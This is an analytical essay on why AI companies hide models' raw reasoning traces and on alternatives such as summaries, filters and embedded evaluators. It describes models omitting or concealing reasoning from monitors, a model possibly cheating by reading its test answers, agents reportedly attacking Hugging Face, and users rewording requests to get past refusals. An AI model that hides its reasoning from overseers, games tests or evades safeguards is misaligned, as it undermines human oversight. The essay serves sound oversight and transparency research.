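Five reasons come up in these announcements and guides. They would have quite different effects on what a user can learn.

**Harmful content.** Anthropic encrypted dangerous passages in 2025, the most direct attempt to keep harmful material out of view. OpenAI removed unsafe material from o3-mini's summaries, apparently for the same reason. A rule like Anthropic's depends on the subject, so it would block some sensitive techniques and leave harmless ones alone. But it helps only when the answer doesn't contain the same material, and in the tests by Li and colleagues a harmful trace seldom came with a safe answer.

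Anthropic warned in 2025 that malicious users might study the visible trace to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. For instance, someone might read why the model refused a request and reword the request to avoid the objection. This is the only stated reason that depends on people learning from traces. But they would learn how to handle a particular model, which is of little use to anyone who loses access to it.

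**Distillation.** Willison took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company didn't want other models to train on its reasoning, and a later Reddit comment by Weil supported that reading. OpenAI now limits how developers can reuse encrypted reasoning from one request to the next, and describes the limits as "safeguards against distillation". Researchers still recovered hidden traces in 2026, and providers responded. To prevent distillation, a company mainly has to stop rivals from collecting traces in bulk, but a person might learn a technique from one or two. Summaries only partly prevent distillation, since Griot and colleagues found that student models still got a good part of the benefit from much shorter traces.

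**Monitoring.** OpenAI originally argued that a trace is useful for oversight only if nobody trains the model to make it presentable. Anthropic raised a related worry, which it called much more speculative. If a model learned during training that people would see its thoughts, it might think in less predictable ways or hide some of them. These concerns apply to a trace about cooking as much as to one about cyber attacks, so they give a company no reason to keep techniques from users. A company could address them and still show users a summary that included every useful step.

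OpenAI gave readability as a reason for keeping o3-mini's raw trace hidden. Anthropic had a similar concern about the tone of Claude 3.7's trace, which it hadn't trained to match the personality of the model's answers. It thought some users would find this frustrating. Hiding a raw trace to give users something more readable could well make a technique easier to learn.

A sample summary in xAI's guide illustrates this. Someone launches a projectile at 30 metres a second, at an angle of 37 degrees, from a cliff 45 metres high, and the model has to find its speed on impact. The summary proposes conservation of energy, which means that the energy the projectile has at the top must equal its energy at the bottom. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, this gives

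v² = 30² + 2 × 10 × 45 = 1,800,

so the speed is about 42.4 metres a second. The summary then gives the general formula and explains why the launch angle makes no difference. A student could use it on any other cliff (as long as air resistance doesn't matter). It would work well in a physics textbook, even though the raw trace stays hidden.

These reasons can all be true, and OpenAI has given at least four of them, but they support different policies. A company that cared only about readability could show a summary and let users open the raw trace. One that cared only about harmful content could adopt Anthropic's former policy, from early 2025, of encrypting the dangerous parts. The general ban on raw traces makes most sense as protection against distillation, or as a way to avoid pressure to tidy up the trace.

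### Whether teaching users is one of them

None of these companies says it hides traces to stop people from learning sensitive skills. Anthropic comes closest in its current guide, which describes summaries as "preventing misuse". That phrase is broad enough to cover teaching, but it could equally refer to jailbreaks or distillation, and the guide doesn't elaborate. The Google and xAI guides describe what developers can see but give no reason for hiding the rest.

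Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to discuss whether visible traces teach sensitive skills when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The announcement that introduced the visible trace also reported trials in which people attempted tasks related to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants with the model got further than they would have with only online information, although every attempt contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In response, Anthropic sped up work on automatic filters and on monitoring how people used the model. It didn't discuss whether reading the trace had helped the participants, or what they could do afterwards without Claude.

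OpenAI's policy for o1, by contrast, was meant to give users the useful ideas from the trace. This makes sense if the company thought the danger lay mainly in what users ask for. A clear explanation of the method is part of what the customer is paying for when the request is harmless. The model is supposed to refuse dangerous requests, so neither the answer nor the summary should contain the method in those cases. A company that takes this view doesn't need a separate rule about teaching.

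A model should help with legitimate requests, such as working out where a holiday photo was taken or finding a flaw in the user's own software, but the same methods work on a stranger's photo or someone else's software. Refusals and content filters don't address techniques that people learn from permitted tasks. The companies' published reasons don't show that they have considered this problem, though they may well have done so privately, and any of them would find it awkward to say publicly that traces teach dangerous skills.

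### What developers object to

The loudest complaints about hidden traces have come from people who build software on these models. When o1 came out, Willison wrote that interpretability and transparency "are everything to me". He saw it as a big step backwards to run a complex prompt without being able to see key details of how the model handled it.

Developers pay for the reasoning whether or not they can see it, which makes this worse. In OpenAI's sample usage record, about 86 per cent of the charge for output is for hidden text. In an example from Google, a short logic puzzle takes 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of answer, so about 63 per cent of the output is hidden. When Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries with Claude 4 and billed in the same way, Willison called it frustrating in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*.

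The companies can fairly reply that the computing costs the same whether or not anyone reads the text. But a developer who sees only a token count can't tell whether the model used those tokens to work on the problem or just repeated itself.

Debugging is the more practical concern. Suppose a model that sorts customers' emails keeps sending complaints about late deliveries to the billing department. The trace might show that the model had interpreted "charge" in the instructions as a payment, which the developer could fix by changing one word. Google advises developers to study the summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That is probably enough to find a mistake in the overall approach, but a small misreading may not count as a key idea, and the model that writes the summary isn't told which detail the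 developer is looking for.

Summaries have also gone missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported 12 empty summaries in an o3 response from August 2025 and one in a GPT-5 response. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that an OpenAI setting had stopped returning anything. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a third developer found that Google's summaries had disappeared from one way of calling Gemini 3 Pro Preview but not from another. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is, and some empty summaries are intentional. Still, someone who depends on summaries to check a product can lose them without warning.

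Developers who need every step can use an open-weight model, if it is good enough for the job. Anthropic's Developer Mode, offered in 2025, was another option, at least for customers large enough to deal with its sales staff. It is hard to satisfy developers while withholding techniques, because a developer repairing a prompt needs to see what the model tried, where it went wrong and why, and someone trying to learn the method would want the same information.

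## What does hiding traces cost, and are there middle courses?

When a company hides a trace, developers lose something, but users also lose one way to check the model's work, and people outside the company lose evidence of how the model behaves. Few of these people need every word the model wrote, so a company may be able to meet most of their needs without publishing raw traces.

### Who needs the raw trace

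Users can often check an answer without a trace. If a model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a user can divide both numbers by 21 to get 51 and 22. These have no common factor greater than 1, so the answer is right. This check neither uses nor teaches Euclid's algorithm. If a model recommends one of three pension plans, the user needs the figures and assumptions behind the choice, but the model can include those in its answer. In the user experiments, seeing the reasoning raised people's trust more reliably than it improved their checking.

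Someone who supervises an agent has to decide whether to let it act. Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete a folder. The user needs to know which folder, what is in it and whether a copy exists, and a record of actions can show all of this. A one-line reason also helps, because if the agent's reason is that the files are temporary but the folder holds last year's invoices, the user can refuse. The user would probably miss that mistake in hundreds of steps of raw reasoning.

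Developers can do most of their debugging with a summary and a tool-use trace. They need the raw reasoning trace mainly when a model has misread a small detail of a prompt.

Outside researchers lose more when companies hide raw traces. To study how models reason, they need many traces in the model's own words, and a summary contains only what a second model kept. They mostly have to study open-weight models instead, so the public knows least about the traces of the most capable models.

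Auditors, who assess a company's models and safety practices from outside, have the strongest case for raw traces. They look for signs that a model is deceiving people or working against its developer, and a summary could leave out the one sentence that shows this. They also need traces that customers never see. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Showing ChatGPT users every raw trace would not have revealed that problem either.

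### How much a trace reveals about the model

A raw trace helps an auditor only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* summarises 2025 experiments in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, then gave separate copies of the models the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One of the six kinds of hint was a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen A. Another was a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the "correct" answer.

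The researchers compared the two sets of answers to tell when a hint had influenced a model, then used another Claude model to check whether the trace mentioned the hint. When the models seemed to have relied on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent.

These percentages may not apply to harder tasks. A model could answer the questions by repeating the hint, so it didn't need to reason. When a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the trace may reveal more. Both models are also old now.

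More worryingly, a model might hide its reasoning deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a 2026 test of whether models can do this. The researchers took problems from established tests of science, programming and other subjects and added an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a particular word. They built more than 13,000 of these tasks and tested 13 reasoning models.

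The leading models followed the instruction in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of their traces. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when a model reasoned for longer. It also fell with further training, more than tenfold in one small open-weight model. Telling models they were being monitored raised their control slightly.

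OpenAI acknowledges that writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for concealing a plan, and the company doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. The result is also compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can leave out an influence without trying to, just as people often can't say what made them choose one product over another.

Partly faithful traces are still useful to someone who can read a lot of them. Suppose an improper influence affects n answers, and each trace has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one trace mentions it is

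1 − 0.75ⁿ.

If traces are independent, the chance that at least one mentions a given influence is 25 per cent for a single trace and about 94 per cent for ten. An auditor with thousands of traces is much better placed to detect the influence than a user with one. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a model might consistently leave out the same kind of influence.

### Oversight and teaching need different things

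An auditor needs to know what the model actually did. A learner needs a method that works, whether or not the model used it.

When Willison gave the model a photo taken near his home, it had access to his approximate location, which may explain its correct second guess. If its trace for that guess had discussed only the hills and plants, an auditor would have misunderstood how the model worked and missed a privacy problem. But a reader could still have learned to compare hills and plants, which is a good way to narrow down where someone took a photo.

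Conversely, a trace can help an auditor without teaching a learner anything. If a trace truthfully recorded that the model remembered a test question from its training data, an auditor would want to know, because the model's score on that test would then mean very little.

Readers can learn a skill from an unfaithful trace only if the method in it is sound. In the hint experiments, the hinted answers were wrong, so any trace that supported one of them contained a mistake, and a reader who trusted it might have learned bad reasoning.

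Evidence that traces are unfaithful weakens the case for publishing them as a form of oversight, but it barely changes the risk that they teach sensitive skills. One clear trace may be enough to teach a motivated user. Oversight, however, can work with a few experts who read many traces, so a company might compromise by showing traces to those experts but not to the public.

### Five arrangements compared

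The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody seems to have tested these arrangements against each other. "Instruction" means how much of a sensitive technique a member of the public could learn.

| Arrangement | Checking | Oversight | Instruction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace for everyone | Possible but slow | Strongest for outside researchers, within the limits of faithfulness | Nearly the whole method, among a lot of clutter | Technically easy, but helps rivals distil the model |
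| Summary for everyone | Good for the overall approach, poor for small slips | Weak, because a second model chooses what to keep | Possibly more than the raw trace | Already common |
| Hazardous passages removed | Good on ordinary subjects | Gaps on the most serious subjects | Less on the subjects the filter covers | Difficult, because filters make many mistakes |
| Actions shown, reasoning withheld | Good for an agent's actions, poor for other answers | Shows what happened but not why | A lot for a competent reader, less for a novice | Easy, and close to what many developers get now |
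| Raw trace for approved evaluators | No help to users | Strong within the agreed scope | Almost none | Possible, but on a small scale and largely on the company's terms |

Publishing every raw trace would help researchers most, but companies have become less willing to do it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, treats protecting "exact reasoning traces" as a matter of cyber safety.

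Showing only the actions has the advantage of not relying on the model's account of itself. Ordinary software can log each command as it runs, so the model can't accidentally omit one, as it may omit a hint from its reasoning. If an agent opens a file that contains the answers to its own test, the log will show that, but not whether the agent was trying to cheat or came across the file while looking for something else. An auditor needs the reasoning to determine that, and even the reasoning might not mention it.

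This arrangement is a poor way to keep people from learning sensitive skills because it mainly hinders novices. The people likely to learn most from a trace, such as competent programmers who are new to security, can manage without the explanations.

### Removing the dangerous passages

Anthropic's early 2025 policy of hiding dangerous passages and showing the rest seems like the natural compromise. It depends on a filter that can recognise which passages are dangerous. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 publicly available filters, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

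The researchers started with 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57 per cent of them unsafe. Four small open-weight models responded to the prompts: two ordinary models and two edited copies that rarely refuse. After dropping incomplete responses, the researchers had 5,000 sets of a prompt, a trace and an answer. Three larger models labelled each part and quoted the text that supported the label, and the researchers kept the majority label. About 46 per cent of the traces and 45 per cent of the answers were unsafe.

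The filters' main score was F1, which falls both when a filter misses unsafe text and when it flags safe text. The filters averaged 75.75 per cent on prompts, 70.53 per cent on answers and 66.31 per cent on traces, so traces were the hardest to judge. The best filter for traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.26 per cent. It missed 13.65 per cent of unsafe traces and flagged 15.77 per cent of safe ones.

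Nearly half of the traces in this test were unsafe, but a company's ordinary customers would produce far fewer. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 traces are unsafe and the filter makes mistakes at the same rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Safe traces | 1,561 | 8,339 | 9,900 |

About 19 of every 20 flagged traces would be harmless. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because the test included many safe traces about alarming subjects, which are harder to judge than traces about recipes. Companies may also have better filters than the ones tested. But people who work legitimately on sensitive subjects, such as security engineers, would probably face most of the false alarms.

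To remove a passage, a filter also has to find it. Only a few of the filters explain their judgements, so Wu and colleagues compared the words in those explanations with the passages that the labelling models had quoted:

overlap score = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the quoted passage).

If a filter writes a 60-word explanation of a 40-word passage and the two share seven words, the score is 14 per cent. The best filter scored 14.88 per cent on traces, which looks very poor.

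The result may not be quite as bad as it looks, because a filter that correctly described the dangerous passage in its own words would get a low score. The average also includes safe traces, which have no dangerous passage to find. The result gives companies no reason to trust these filters to make precise cuts, but it doesn't prove that they would cut the wrong text, because Wu and colleagues didn't have them remove anything.

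Determined users could make traces harder to filter. When the prompts were written in a simple cipher, the best filter's score on traces fell to 38.85 per cent.

Even a perfect filter of this kind wouldn't solve the problem with sensitive skills. The risk categories in TRACE include extremism and hate speech, which are often recognisable from a single passage. But a method for locating photos consists of ordinary remarks about road signs and vegetation, and a method for finding software flaws may look like normal engineering. A filter strict enough to remove such methods would remove the useful part of many harmless traces. A redaction can also show the reader where the important step was, and the answer may contain that step anyway.

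A cruder version would be more practical. The company could show most traces in full and replace any flagged trace with a short summary. The filter would then only have to judge each trace as a whole, and if it flagged a harmless one, users would still see the summary.

### Would a summary teach less?

A summary could teach a person more than the raw trace, even though it contains less, because people rarely absorb everything they read. Student models generally did learn less from shorter text, keeping only part of the benefit when researchers shortened the traces.

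Let k be the share of the useful steps that the summary keeps, s the share of those steps that a reader learns, and r the share that the same reader would learn from the raw trace. The summary teaches more if

k × s > r.

In an invented example, a raw trace has ten useful steps scattered among several hundred. A patient reader learns two of them, so r is 0.2. A summary keeps six of the ten, and the reader learns 70 per cent of those, so k × s is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That is about four steps, twice as many as from the raw trace. If the summary kept only two steps, k × s would be 0.14, and the reader would learn more from the raw trace. With these numbers, the reader learns more from the summary if it keeps at least three of the ten steps.

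No experiment has measured k, s or r for a sensitive skill, but there is some reason to think s is much larger than r. People rated summaries of R1's traces as far easier to follow than the originals, and Kumar and colleagues' participants learned from short explanations that a model had written for them. A reader who understands the outline will also know which missing details to ask the model for.

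However, some skills depend on details that a summary would drop, such as exactly how a tool's output looked when a step failed. A raw trace might also teach an experienced reader things that neither the model nor the summariser would point out. It could well teach experts more than a summary would, and novices less.

What a summary keeps may matter more than how long it is. Suppose a model has found the faulty formula behind a wrong total in a spreadsheet. Three summaries of the same trace could serve quite different purposes:

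| Summary | Lets the user check the result? | Teaches the method? |
|---|---|---|
| There is an error in column D. | Barely | No |
| Cell D14 adds rows 2 to 12 and leaves out row 13. | Yes, in seconds | Very little |
| Comparing each subtotal with the rows above it showed that the first mismatch was in D14. | Yes, with more work | Yes |

The second summary gives the evidence for the result without describing the search that led to it. This works as a middle course when a result is easier to check than to find. A company would have to tell the summarising model to write this way, and none of the companies' guides mention doing so. Anthropic's summaries are supposed to preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, so they are closer to the third summary.

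Showing only the evidence won't work for every skill. When a model locates a photo, the evidence is a list of clues and their meanings, which reveals most of the skill. Finding software flaws is an intermediate case. An engineer who has to confirm and repair a flaw needs to see the faulty code and understand why it is faulty. Explaining the flaw doesn't teach a general way to search for flaws, but it would help the engineer recognise the same kind of flaw in another program.

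### Raw traces for approved evaluators

A company can also keep raw traces from the public but show them to outsiders it has approved. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Under a closer arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees now work in its offices with internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)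 reports that Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' findings. It can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

METR's publications that autumn show both the benefit and the limit of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They had only an internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, but it removed nothing. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

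Evaluators who see more confidential material have more that a company will want to remove. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as they would if an auditor's conclusions rested on raw traces that readers weren't allowed to see.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), but their access is narrower than that promise suggests.

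Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most specific terms for access to raw traces, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab says its staff can read them for six weeks from early December, for a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

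Apollo's pilot bears most directly on faithfulness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their four questions is whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning if a model tried to undermine its developer's controls. An answer based on OpenAI's own models would be much more informative than hint experiments on models from 2025. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

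Critics think the programme is too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

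EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo too was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo wouldn't be able to answer its questions. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI now treats "one part of one model's training" as the full scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

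For oversight, approved access is still the best of the five arrangements short of publishing everything. The evaluators can read thousands of traces, including those from training, and almost nobody else learns a technique from them. Its main weakness is that the company chooses the evaluators and largely controls what they see. Other researchers also can't easily repeat the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

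Approved access doesn't help a user who wants to check an answer or a developer who is fixing a broken prompt, so a company would have to combine it with other measures. A sensible combination would give users evidence-based summaries, anyone supervising an agent a full record of its actions, and evaluators the raw traces. Developers who need raw traces could apply for them, as Anthropic's customers could in 2025.

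An evaluator with access to raw traces could also help find out what traces teach by running the spreadsheet trial on a leading model, which outside researchers can't do while those traces stay hidden. OpenAI's first assessments probably won't cover this, because they focus on alignment and safeguards.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these arrangements restricts someone who runs an open-weight model. People can even edit such a model so that it rarely refuses, as was done with two of the four models in TRACE.

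A single company that hides its model's traces therefore protects only the techniques that its model can demonstrate and open-weight models can't. Hiding the trace of an ordinary task, such as recognising a Californian number plate, protects nothing. If the trace shows a new way of finding software flaws, hiding it might keep the technique from spreading until an open-weight model can do the same work. That delay could be valuable if engineers use it to repair the flaws.

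The same openness also helps researchers. Wu and colleagues could build their test without a company's permission, and anyone who doubts their results can regenerate the traces. If governments restricted the release of new open-weight models, researchers would lose some of these benefits, but people who had already downloaded older models would still have them.

Before a company hides a technique, it should check whether a downloadable model already writes it out.
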